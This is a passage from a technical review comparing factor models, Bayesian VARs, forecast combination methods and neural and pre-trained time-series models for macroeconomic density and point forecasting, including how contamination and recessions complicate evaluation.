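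Even a fair comparison is noisy. If the difference between two models' log scores has a standard deviation of 1 from quarter to quarter, the standard error of the summed difference over 184 quarters is about 14 points, so a lead of 13 could easily be luck.

The two 2026 studies described earlier compared whole predictive distributions, but they did not settle whether factor models or VARs forecast better. Hiraki and colleagues found little difference between their factor model and a VAR once both had changing volatility. In the tests of Grob and colleagues, the VARs that did worse than the DFM had constant variances. Older studies are more useful for understanding why the models perform as they do.

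### Large VARs without factors

Shrinkage lets a VAR use as many series as a DFM. The usual choice is the Minnesota prior, which treats each series as a random walk unless the data suggest otherwise. If the series have the same scale, the prior for the coefficient on lag s of series j in the equation for series i is

```
mean      1 if i = j and s = 1, otherwise 0
variance  λ² / s²
```

The single number λ sets the prior's overall tightness. If λ is 0.2, the prior standard deviation is 0.2 for a coefficient on the first lag and 0.05 for one on the fourth. For growth rates, all the prior means are zero. Bańbura and colleagues estimate λ along with the coefficients. Their VAR for 26 euro-area series has 105 coefficients in each equation, and they had only 31 usable quarters of data for their first forecast. Least squares has no unique solution with so few observations, but the prior supplies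 the missing information.

A prior that treats every series alike does not treat every principal component alike. In a regression on standardised series, shrinkage keeps this fraction of the least-squares coefficient on component j:

```
fraction kept = T dⱼ / ( T dⱼ + σ²/τ² )
```

A Bayesian regression that shrinks coefficients toward zero multiplies the least-squares coefficient on principal component j by Tdⱼ/(Tdⱼ + σ²/τ²), where T is the number of observations, dⱼ is the component's eigenvalue, σ² is the error variance and τ² is the prior variance of each coefficient. Suppose that all pairs of 100 standardized series have a correlation of 0.25, as they would with one factor and loadings of 0.5. The first eigenvalue is then 25.75 and the other 99 are 0.75. With 240 observations and σ²/τ² equal to 1,000, the forecast keeps 86 percent of the coefficient on the first component and 15 percent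 of each of the others. A one-factor model would keep all of the first coefficient and none of the others.

A factor moves all 100 series together, so 100 tiny coefficients can add up to a large response to it. A large response to one series' idiosyncratic component needs a large coefficient on that series, which the prior discourages. Christine De Mol, Domenico Giannone and Lucrezia Reichlin proved in 2008 that if the data have a factor structure, the shrinkage forecast converges to the forecast of someone who knew the factors as the number of series and the sample size grow, provided the prior tightens at a suitable rate. Their result covers only point forecasts, so shrinkage and factor models can still give intervals of different widths.

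In *Large Bayesian vector auto regressions* (2010), Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin fitted Bayesian vector autoregressions (VARs) to 131 monthly US series. Larger models forecast better than small ones if the prior tightened as series were added, and about 20 series were enough for most of the gain. In *Forecasting with Medium and Large Bayesian VARs* (2013), Koop used 168 US series and found that Bayesian VARs tended to forecast better than factor methods. Priors that could drop variables from some equations did no better than the simple Minnesota prior.

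### A comparison on euro-area data

Bańbura, Giannone and Lenza compared two Bayesian VARs with a three-factor DFM on their 26 series, forecasting each quarter from 2004 to 2012. The table gives mean squared errors for forecasts of the average change over the horizon, relative to those of a random walk with drift.

| Series | VAR in levels, 1 quarter | 4 quarters | VAR in changes, 1 quarter | 4 quarters | DFM, 1 quarter | 4 quarters |
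|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Investment | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Government consumption | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Loans to households | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Consumer prices | 1.00 | 2.54 | 0.96 | 1.79 | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Short-term interest rate | 0.67 | 1.46 | 0.57 | 1.64 | 0.72 | 1.75 |

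Each model beat the random walk for 20 or 21 of the 26 series when forecasting one quarter ahead, but for only 12 or 13 when forecasting four quarters ahead. No model forecast consumer prices a year ahead as well as the random walk did, probably because inflation expectations were steady throughout the period.

Bańbura and colleagues conclude that the three models perform similarly, and their forecasts are highly correlated. But the VAR in changes was more accurate than the DFM for 21 of the 26 series one quarter ahead. The DFM did well on the series that follow the business cycle most closely, such as investment and unemployment, and poorly on loans and government consumption.

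The DFM's idiosyncratic components have no autocorrelation, which could explain much of this. The model forecasts each of them to be zero next quarter. If household lending has grown unusually fast for a year, for reasons unrelated to the factors, this DFM forecasts that the excess growth will vanish next quarter, whereas the VARs can use the series' own past. Adding a lag of each idiosyncratic component to the DFM would have made the comparison fairer. The study also scored only point forecasts, so it didn't test the intervals.

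Most of the models' conditional forecasts were also similar. When Bańbura and colleagues assumed that world GDP would be 0.1 percent higher than expected, all three models gave similar paths for euro-area output, trade and prices. They differed mainly on the long-term interest rate.

### Economic models

Amisano and Geweke took their DSGE model, which builds on economic theory, from Frank Smets and Raf Wouters. In this model, prices and wages adjust slowly, and seven kinds of shock drive the economy. The table lists joint log scores for one-quarter-ahead forecasts of seven series from three models and three ways of combining them. All the forecasts average over the posterior draws.

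| Forecast | 1966–2011 | 1966–1984 | 1985–2007 | 2008–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFM | −1083.86 | −540.66 | −437.97 | −105.23 |
| DSGE model | −1097.03 | −559.74 | −436.55 | −100.75 |
| VAR in growth rates | −1122.43 | −609.05 | −410.87 | −102.50 |
| Equal-weight pool | −1036.72 | −526.06 | −411.36 | −99.30 |
| Pool with re-optimised weights | −1043.41 | −529.97 | −407.58 | −104.73 |
| Bayesian model averaging | −1084.96 | −541.75 | −411.97 | −101.68 |

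In the last two rows, the weights start again from one third each at the beginning of each period.

The DFM had the best score of the three models over the whole sample, but its lead came entirely from the years before 1985. From 1985 on, it scored 6 points below the DSGE model and 30 below the VAR. The DFM also used five series that the other two did not have: stock returns, unemployment, two interest rate spreads and money growth. The overall ranking is therefore weak evidence for the factor structure itself. All three models assumed constant variances, so the scores before 1985 partly reflect which model happened to give the most probability to large shocks.

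### Why a simple average won

A prediction pool is a weighted average of the models' predictive densities. To simulate from an equal-weight pool, the forecaster can draw the same number of future paths from each model. The equal-weight pool scored 47 points above the DFM, which means its predictive density at the actual outcome was 29 percent higher in a typical quarter.

A pool of models can forecast better than every model in it because the models do badly at different times. Suppose one model gives the actual outcome a density of 0.4 in one quarter and 0.1 in the next, while another gives 0.1 and then 0.4. Multiplied over the two quarters, each model's density is 0.04. A pool that weights them equally has a density of 0.25 in each quarter, which multiplies to 0.0625.

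The pool also limits the loss from a bad forecast. With three models, its density is at least a third of the best model's, so its log score in any quarter is at most log 3, or 1.1 points, below that model's. A single model's score can be any amount below the pool's.

The DFM contributed most to the equal-weight pool. Removing it lowered the pool's score by 32.1 points, compared with 12.1 for the DSGE model and 12.6 for the VAR. All three models did badly in the most surprising quarters, but the DFM usually did least badly. In the 50 quarters with the lowest average scores, it did about as well as the pool. The VAR had most of its losses relative to the pool in those quarters and did best in ordinary ones. The DFM's score relative to the pool had a correlation of −0.50 with the DSGE model's and −0.31 with the VAR's, so it tended to help when they did badly. Amisano and Geweke compare it to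 a financial asset that moves against the market. But nearly all of this benefit also came before 1985. In 2008–2011 the DFM added only 0.1 points to the pool, and in the last quarter of 2008 the DSGE model stood out.

Bayesian model averaging uses the same densities as the equal-weight pool but scored 48 points lower. It weights the models by their probabilities, which diverge quickly. The DFM's 13-point lead over the DSGE model implies odds of about 500,000 to 1. By early 1972 the DFM had more than 99 percent of the weight. The paper's text lists the DFM among the models that lost their weight, but its table gives the DFM an average weight of 0.91. The weights then hardly moved during 1985–2007, although the VAR outscored the DFM by 27 points in those years.

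The arithmetic shows why averaging could not have won. Let Dₖ be the density that model k gave to the entire sample, which is the product of its quarterly densities. Starting from equal weights, model averaging gives the sample a density of

```
( D₁ + D₂ + D₃ ) / 3
```

Model averaging averages the three models' densities over the whole history, so its density is never higher than the best model's, and is a third of it when one model dominates. Here the DFM dominates, so the log score is the DFM's −1083.86 less log 3, which gives the −1084.96 in the table. A pool instead averages the densities each quarter. Model averaging makes sense if one model is true throughout, but the calibration tests had already ruled that out for these three. Dynamic model averaging, described earlier, reduces the problem by giving older evidence less weight.

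Over the whole sample, a pool whose weights were chosen to maximise the past log score scored 7 points below one with equal weights. The best fixed weights in hindsight were 0.32, 0.30 and 0.38, and they would have beaten equal weights by only 0.14 points. The score changes little near the best weights, so estimating them introduced more error than it removed. Re-optimising helped only in 1985–2007, when the best pool put most of its weight on the VAR. Equal weights also worked well here because each model came from a family with a good forecasting record. They would work less well in a pool with several poor models.

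### Treating the forecasts as factors

A pool can't correct an error that its models share. If they all forecast inflation a point too high, every weighted average will be too high as well. Bayesian predictive synthesis, which McAlinn and West (2017), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, developed from earlier theory on combining expert opinions, can correct it by treating the forecasts as data. If model j issues the density hⱼ, the combined forecast is

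```
p( y | h₁, …, h_J ) = ∫ α( y | x₁, …, x_J ) · h₁(x₁) ⋯ h_J(x_J) dx₁ ⋯ dx_J
```

Each xⱼ is an unobserved value drawn from model j's density, and α is the forecast the user would make if the models had announced those exact values. McAlinn and West make α a regression with coefficients that change over time:

```
y(t) = θ₀(t) + θ₁(t) x₁(t) + … + θ_J(t) x_J(t) + ν(t)
```

This has the form of a factor model in which each model's forecasts define a factor. The coefficients follow random walks, and how fast they change depends on a discount factor, which is the same as a forgetting factor. A Gibbs sampler alternates between drawing the coefficients and variances given the factor values x, and drawing x given the coefficients and the outcomes.

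Suppose two models give normal forecasts with means 3 and 4, each with variance 1, and the regression estimated from past errors has an intercept of −1.5, coefficients of 0.5 and a residual variance of 0.3. Synthesis then gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.8, while an equal-weight pool gives a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 1.25. The regression coefficients don't have to be positive or add up to one.

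McAlinn and West combined four small regressions that forecast US inflation from its past values, two of which also use interest rates and unemployment. They evaluated the forecasts for the 100 quarters from 1990 to 2014. The log scores in the table are relative to synthesis fitted separately to each horizon.

| Method | Squared error, 1 quarter | 4 quarters | Log score, 1 quarter | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
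| Most accurate single model | 0.060 | 0.416 | −8.6 | −97.8 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.062 | 0.488 | −9.0 | −100.3 |
| Equal-weight pool | 0.058 | 0.428 | −8.8 | −80.5 |
| Synthesis fitted to 1 quarter, projected forward | – | 0.400 | – | −166.0 |
| Synthesis fitted to each horizon | 0.051 | 0.369 | 0 | 0 |

One quarter ahead, synthesis cut the squared error by 11 percent relative to the pool and assigned the outcomes about 9 percent higher density. Four quarters ahead, the density was more than twice the pool's, because the four models' intervals were too narrow at that horizon and the regression widened them. Projecting the one-quarter version forward lost this benefit and scored far below even the equal-weight pool, so forecasters need to fit the method separately for each horizon.

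McAlinn, Aastveit and colleagues (2018), in *Multivariate Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, extended the method to six monthly US series and five VARs with different lags and changing coefficients. Over 2001–2015, its joint log score one month ahead was 31 points above the best VAR's. Its squared error for inflation was about half the best VAR's at 12 months ahead and about a third at 24 months. The main exception was wages, which a one-lag VAR forecast better at both 12 and 24 months.

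These long-horizon gains are hard to interpret because the study does not include a simple autoregression or no-change forecast as a baseline. The VARs forecast so poorly two years ahead that almost any correction would have helped. The study also omits the equal-weight pool, which was the strongest competitor in Amisano and Geweke's comparison. Both synthesis papers use priors and discount factors that led to good forecasts, so the results may partly reflect hindsight. Neither paper includes a DFM among the models it combines, although the method allows it.

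### Objections to factor models

A break in the loadings can harm forecasts from a factor model with constant loadings, as critics argue, but how much depends on the form of the break. Suppose 100 series have loadings of 0.5, and each loading then changes by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average loading changes by only about 0.02, so the estimated factor, a weighted average of the series, stays nearly the same. If all the loadings fall by the same proportion, the effect is the same as if the factor had become less volatile, which stochastic volatility can capture.

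Forecasts of an individual series are more vulnerable to changes in the loadings. If a series' loading falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the forecaster expects a factor value of −3 in a recession, the old loading gives a common component of −1.5 instead of −0.9. The worst case is when the loadings of related series change together, because the errors no longer average out. Something like this may have happened to money and credit in the euro area, which grew much more slowly after 2007 than the conditional forecasts of Bańbura and colleagues implied.

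Their two VARs had the same problem, so instability is not a reason to prefer a VAR to the DFM. Letting every loading change over time is not an obvious remedy, since it raised forecast errors in Koop and Korobilis's financial index. It is simpler to re-estimate the loadings on recent data, or to combine the DFM's forecasts with those of models that would fail in different ways.

The evidence supports a second complaint, that the gains are limited to certain variables and periods. They are largest for real activity in Stock and Watson's 2002 experiment and in the euro-area comparison, and Koop and Potter found none a year ahead. Defenders can reply that a model that does well in turbulent quarters is valuable even if it is mediocre in calm ones, and Amisano and Geweke's results before 1985 fit this. The defense is weaker for later years, because the DFM added almost nothing to their pool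 during the financial crisis, though that period covers only 16 quarters, too few to show that the advantage has gone.

A large Bayesian VAR can extract much the same information without factors, which casts doubt on the need for them. A DFM still has a practical advantage when data arrive late or at different frequencies. To fill gaps with the Kalman filter, a VAR with 100 series and four lags needs a state of 400 elements, while a DFM with three factors and four lags needs 12, or 112 if the state includes the idiosyncratic components. This advantage disappears with a complete quarterly panel, and a forecaster who can run both models should pool their forecasts.

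## How the forecasts compare with machine-learning forecasters

Nearly all the models compared so far are linear and learn only from the panel they forecast. Machine-learning forecasters can fit nonlinear patterns, and many learn from thousands of series. Researchers usually judge these forecasters by their point forecasts, so working out which sources of uncertainty their intervals include takes some care.

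### Networks trained across many series

DeepAR, which David Salinas and colleagues at Amazon introduced in 2017, is a neural network with one set of weights for all series. At each date it updates a vector h that summarises a series' past, and converts h into the mean and standard deviation of the next value:

```
hᵢ(t) = R( hᵢ(t−1), yᵢ(t−1), xᵢ(t) )
yᵢ(t) ~ N( μ(hᵢ(t)), σ(hᵢ(t))² )
```

Here x holds known inputs such as the month of the year, and R, μ and σ are functions whose weights maximise the log density of the past values of all the series together. To forecast, the program draws the next value, feeds it back into the network as if it were data, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast horizon. A few hundred such paths give the forecast intervals, which can widen after a large shock because σ depends on the recent past.

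These paths look like a DFM's, but they are plug-in forecasts that ignore uncertainty about the weights, which are fixed at one estimate. The program also draws each series' shocks independently, which makes intervals for sums of related series too narrow, as in the earlier two-series example. In 2019, Salinas and colleagues added a covariance matrix made of a few shared components plus a diagonal, the same form that a factor model implies.

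Training across series also helps less in macroeconomics than in retail, because economic series move together. If every pair of 100 series has a correlation of 0.2, their average is only about as precise as the average of five independent series. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2024), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, tried DeepAR on monthly US data and found it no more accurate overall than a small network fitted to each series separately.

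### Neural models with a latent state

Some neural models keep a low-dimensional state, as a DFM does. In the deep state-space model of Syama Sundar Rangapuram and colleagues (2018), a network uses known inputs to set the coefficients and variances of a small linear state-space model for each series. The Kalman filter computes the likelihood and handles missing values, and forecasts are made by sampling future paths. Each series has its own state, so the model does not forecast the series jointly.

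The deep factor model, which Yuyang Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, has factors that all the series share:

```
yᵢ(t) = λᵢ′ g(t) + rᵢ(t)        g(t) = output of a network with known inputs
```

This resembles a DFM, but g(t) has no shock. Once the network is trained, the future values of g(t) are fixed, so all the uncertainty comes from the series-specific terms rᵢ(t), which are independent of one another. The model could give each series an interval of the right width and still miss the dependence between the series. In the two-series example, the model would set the correlation between the forecast errors to zero.

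*Deep Dynamic Factor Models* (Andreini, Izzo and Ricco, 2020) stays closer to the DFM. It uses a neural network to compress hundreds of series into a few latent states and lets the series depend on those states nonlinearly. The model forecast better than a state-of-the-art DFM in a real-time test on US data. It can forecast the series jointly because they share the same states, but training still gives a single estimate of the weights.

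### Pre-trained models

Developers train time series foundation models once on a very large collection of series. The user then supplies the history of a new series and gets a forecast without refitting the model. Amazon's Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) has 120 million parameters, and Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, has 330 million.

They express uncertainty in different ways. The original Chronos converts values into discrete tokens and predicts the next token, as a language model does, so the user can sample paths. Moirai, from Salesforce, outputs a parametric distribution in its first version. TimesFM-3 outputs nine quantiles for each future date, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Models of this kind learn a quantile q at level τ by minimising the pinball loss:

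```
loss = max{ τ( y − q ),  (1 − τ)( q − y ) }
```

If q is the forecast of the 10th percentile, an outcome one unit below q adds a loss of 0.9, and an outcome one unit above adds 0.1. The average loss is lowest when outcomes fall below q a tenth of the time. The CRPS is twice the average of this loss over all quantile levels.

TimesFM-3's nine quantiles give much less information than 10,000 posterior draws. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) points out that the widest interval they can give is 80 percent. The quantiles also describe each series and date separately. In the two-series example, they would be the same whether or not the forecast errors were correlated, yet the 80 percent interval for the sum is ± 2.29 with the correlation and ± 1.87 without it. TimesFM-3 can take several series as input, which may improve each forecast, but the output is still a separate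 set of quantiles for each series. For joint future paths, the review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) suggests simulating from a VAR or using neural models that generate whole distributions.

Pre-trained models can reflect some parameter uncertainty even though their weights are fixed. Suppose each training series consists of independent values with variance one around its own mean, and these means vary across series with variance one. After four observations of a new series, its mean has a posterior variance of 0.2, so the correct forecast variance is 1.2. A network trained on enough such series will give intervals that match this variance, because doing so minimises its loss. The training data act as a prior, so the intervals may be wrong for a series unlike those used in training. The intervals still leave out uncertainty about the network's weights.

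Andrea Carriero, Davide Pettenuzzo and Shubhranshu Shekhar trained *MACROCAST*, a model with only one million parameters, on about ten million simulated series. At each forecast origin they train it further on panels simulated from a DFM, Bayesian VARs and autoregressions, and on resampled blocks of the data available at that date. They fix the DFM's parameters at one estimate per origin, so the panels simulated from it do not reflect uncertainty about those parameters.

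| Method | Form of the forecast | Joint across series | Parameter uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian DFM | Simulated paths | Yes | Yes |
| DeepAR | Simulated paths | Not in the original version | No |
| Deep state-space and deep factor models | Simulated paths | No | No |
| Original Chronos | Simulated paths | No | Partly, learned from the training series |
| TimesFM-3 and MACROCAST | Nine quantiles per series and date | No | Partly, learned from the training series |

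### Tests on macroeconomic panels

Two studies by Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar compare pre-trained models with a factor model and a Bayesian VAR on FRED-MD. The 2024 paper, revised in August 2026, forecasts 120 series from 1985 to 2019 using revised data. The *MACROCAST* paper forecasts 123 series from 1999 to 2024 using the data available at each date, and measures errors against figures published about six months later. It excludes forecasts for the first half of 2020. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to a one-lag autoregression, as medians across series.

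| Model | Revised data, 1 month | 3 months | 12 months | Real-time data, current month | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 1.004 | 1.007 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 1.007 | 1.017 | 1.029 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.995 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.003 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.979 | 0.952 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | – | – | – | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.995 |

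The real-time study has data only up to the previous month, so its current-month forecast corresponds to the other study's one-month forecast. Chronos-2 beat the factor model in every column, by roughly 2 to 4 percent on revised data and 1 to 3 percent on real-time data. These gains are small, and no model improved much on the autoregression when forecasting a year ahead.

The differences are larger for some individual series. For employment one month after the release month, *MACROCAST* had a ratio of 0.75, compared with 0.86 for the Bayesian VAR and 0.87 for the factor model. For the federal funds rate, the VAR's and the factor model's errors were more than 50 percent higher than the autoregression's, while the pre-trained models' errors were 10 to 14 percent lower. The VAR was the most accurate for industrial production.

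Older pre-trained models sometimes failed badly. On revised data, the worst one-month ratio across the 120 series was 7.3 for Lag-Llama and 1.5 for an earlier version of TimesFM, but only 1.1 for the factor model. Forecasting the VAR's residuals with TimesFM and adding the result to the VAR's forecast lowered TimesFM's worst ratio to 1.15. Carriero and colleagues attribute this to the two models' forecast errors being nearly uncorrelated. However, they measured the correlation across series of the models' relative accuracy, which was 0.07 one month ahead. That shows the models do well on different series, but not that their errors offset each other on the same series.

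Both studies use a regression on principal components as their factor model, not a Bayesian DFM. When a series' latest figure is a month late, the real-time study uses the previous month's value instead. A DFM with a Kalman filter would forecast the missing figure from the other series, so the study doesn't test one of the DFM's main strengths.

Neither study tests prediction intervals. *MACROCAST* produces nine quantiles but scores only the median, and Carriero and colleagues leave density forecasts to later research. Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested intervals on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, but did not include a factor model. TimesFM-3's 80 percent intervals contained 76 percent of outcomes, compared with 78 percent for Chronos-2 and 79 percent for a combination of classical methods. These averages are close to 80 percent, but they do not show how often the intervals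 contain the outcome during a recession.

There is more evidence on density forecasts from models that researchers fit to the panel itself. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) compares the log scores of several methods, including DeepAR and Bayesian regression trees. The Hemisphere Neural Network, which has separate parts for the mean and the variance, clearly had the best score. Researchers have also tested density forecasts from Bayesian nonlinear models on the quarterly database FRED-QD. *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* evaluates joint and separate densities for GDP, employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate, and *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors* uses energy scores for 22 series. In the calibration tests described earlier, neither the random forest nor the DFM outperformed the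 other in all three economies.

There is little direct evidence on whether pre-trained models give better predictive distributions than a Bayesian DFM. A fair test would include stochastic volatility in the DFM and score the joint forecast of all the series as well as the forecast for each one.

### Overlap, revisions and recessions

A past forecast origin is a fair test only if the model has learned nothing from later data. Pre-trained models often fail this condition because they are trained on the same public archives that are used to test them. Ebrahim and El-Kotory cite a finding that only about 6 percent of 401 evaluation data sets were absent from the training data of all 22 models examined. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark that accidentally included three data sets from the tested models' training data. The paper reports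 squared errors 47 to 184 percent lower for those models than for the best models without the overlap. An error can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the upper figure probably measures how much larger the other models' errors were.

Including a series in a model's training data does not always improve its forecasts of that series much. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) tested four Chronos models on rain gauges whose records were in the training files and on nearby gauges whose records were not, in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* The models did slightly worse on the gauges from the training files. After adjusting for difficulty, any advantage from overlap was at most about 5 percent of the models' loss. When Yang and colleagues planted exact copies of series in the training data, most models needed 8 to 80 exposures to a series before they forecast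 it detectably better, and Moirai showed no effect even after 320.

This is only partly reassuring for economic data. Both groups of gauges recorded the same storms, so the study doesn't measure the benefit of training on related series. The 2008 recession appears in thousands of economic series, so a model can learn its typical course without training on the series it is asked to forecast. In the 2024 study, TimesFM's median error for housing series a year ahead was 44 percent below the autoregression's because it predicted the 2007–09 housing collapse, which happened long before the model was trained.

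To measure how much a model gains from data from after the forecast date, Carriero and colleagues estimated the VAR and the factor model on data up to December 2022 and then repeated the forecasts for 1985 to 2019. Both models became much more accurate than the pre-trained ones. However, this doesn't show how much the pre-trained models gained from later data, because such data may help a small model more than one with millions of weights.

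*MACROCAST* avoids this overlap by using only simulated series and the data available at each date. Its accuracy is close to Chronos-2's, which suggests that gains of a few percent do not require overlap. However, its data transformations were chosen using the full sample.

Data revisions create a related problem, because a model trained on final figures learns relationships that forecasters could not have seen in the first releases. *MACROCAST*'s further training uses each month's panel as agencies had published it by that month, including earlier revisions but no later ones, whereas Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 come already trained on whatever data their developers used.

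Another remedy is to test only on data published after training. Ebrahim and El-Kotory forecast 101 FRED-MD series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the end of TimesFM-3's documented training data. The average error, scaled by the error of a naive forecast on each series' past data, was 0.607 for TimesFM-3 and 0.540 for an automatically chosen autoregressive model. The difference was not statistically significant. All the forecasts started from the same month, so this is close to a single trial. New data may also be easier or harder to forecast for reasons unrelated to whether a model has seen them. In the rain-gauge study, data from after the models' release were easier to forecast, by about twice the difference that Yang and colleagues wanted to measure.

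Live forecasting completely rules out overlap between training and test data. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests text-based language models this way, by having them nowcast figures that agencies have not yet published. Live testing is slow, since a year of it gives only four GDP outcomes.

The small number of recessions limits all these tests. The real-time FRED-MD study covers 25 years, but without early 2020 it includes only the US recessions of 2001 and 2007–09. *MACROCAST* reports that Pablo Guerron-Quintana and colleagues found Chronos-2 better than a Bayesian VAR on average, with the largest advantage in crises. The crisis result depends on a handful of episodes, which are also the ones most likely to be reflected in the training data.

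Patterns from one downturn may also mislead in the next. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) combined regression trees with linear terms to forecast US quarterly data. From 2007 to 2019, its error for next-quarter unemployment was 33 percent lower than that of an autoregression. After the interest rate rises of 2022, the linear terms wrongly signalled a recession, which made several forecasts of real activity less accurate.

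### What each approach needs

Pre-trained models are most useful when histories are short. With only the last 24 months of each M4 series, TimesFM-3 had an average scaled error of 1.05, compared with 1.10 for a combination of classical methods and 1.18 for the automatic autoregressive model. With 48 months, the combination had caught up. A network trained from scratch needs far more data. Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing BISTRO*, found that the Bank for International Settlements' macroeconomic data were not enough to train Moirai's architecture reliably. The released Moirai also did poorly on macroeconomic series, which made up about 0.1 percent of its training data. Further training on the bank's data improved it, but Carriero and colleagues gained little from further training on FRED-MD. A Bayesian DFM can forecast from about 60 quarters of data because its priors supply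 part of the information.

Pre-trained models also take less computing time, if someone else has already trained them. TimesFM-3 took 47 milliseconds per series on an ordinary processor, or about nine seconds for 200 series, while Bai and Wang's Gibbs sampler needed up to 20 minutes for a panel of that size. *MACROCAST* needed 28 hours of initial training on one graphics processor, and takes up to 45 minutes for each new data release. However, TimesFM-3's licence forbids commercial use.

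Unlike pre-trained models, a DFM gives the forecaster factors to inspect. Jing, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting with Factor-Augmented Time Series Foundation Models*, propose feeding a DFM's factors into a pre-trained model so that users can adjust the factors.

Models with a Kalman filter handle missing data most easily. *MACROCAST* replaces each gap with a learned code, and how well its prediction intervals adjust for missing data depends on the gaps in the series it was trained on.

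Like DFMs, several pre-trained models can now condition their forecasts on assumed future values of other series. In a retail example from *Chronos-2* (2026), the user assumed a permanent promotion, which had never occurred in the history. The model forecast high sales, with much wider bands. Links between series are harder to learn than patterns within one series, because real training data with several related series are scarce. Ravazzolo (2026), in *Discussion of the paper “From Univariate to Universal Forecasting”*, notes that Chronos-2 relies on synthetic data to learn these links.

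These forecasts describe associations and have the same limits as a DFM's conditional forecasts. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) tested Chronos-2 and another pre-trained model, TiRex-2, on 12,150 simulated cases with known causes. Both models predicted the level of the outcome better than any other method that did not know the true model. But Chronos-2 got the direction of a cause's effect right in only 68 percent of cases and TiRex-2 in 67 percent, compared with 77 percent for a simple regression. A forecaster can impose an identified policy shock in a DFM, but these models offer no direct way to do so.
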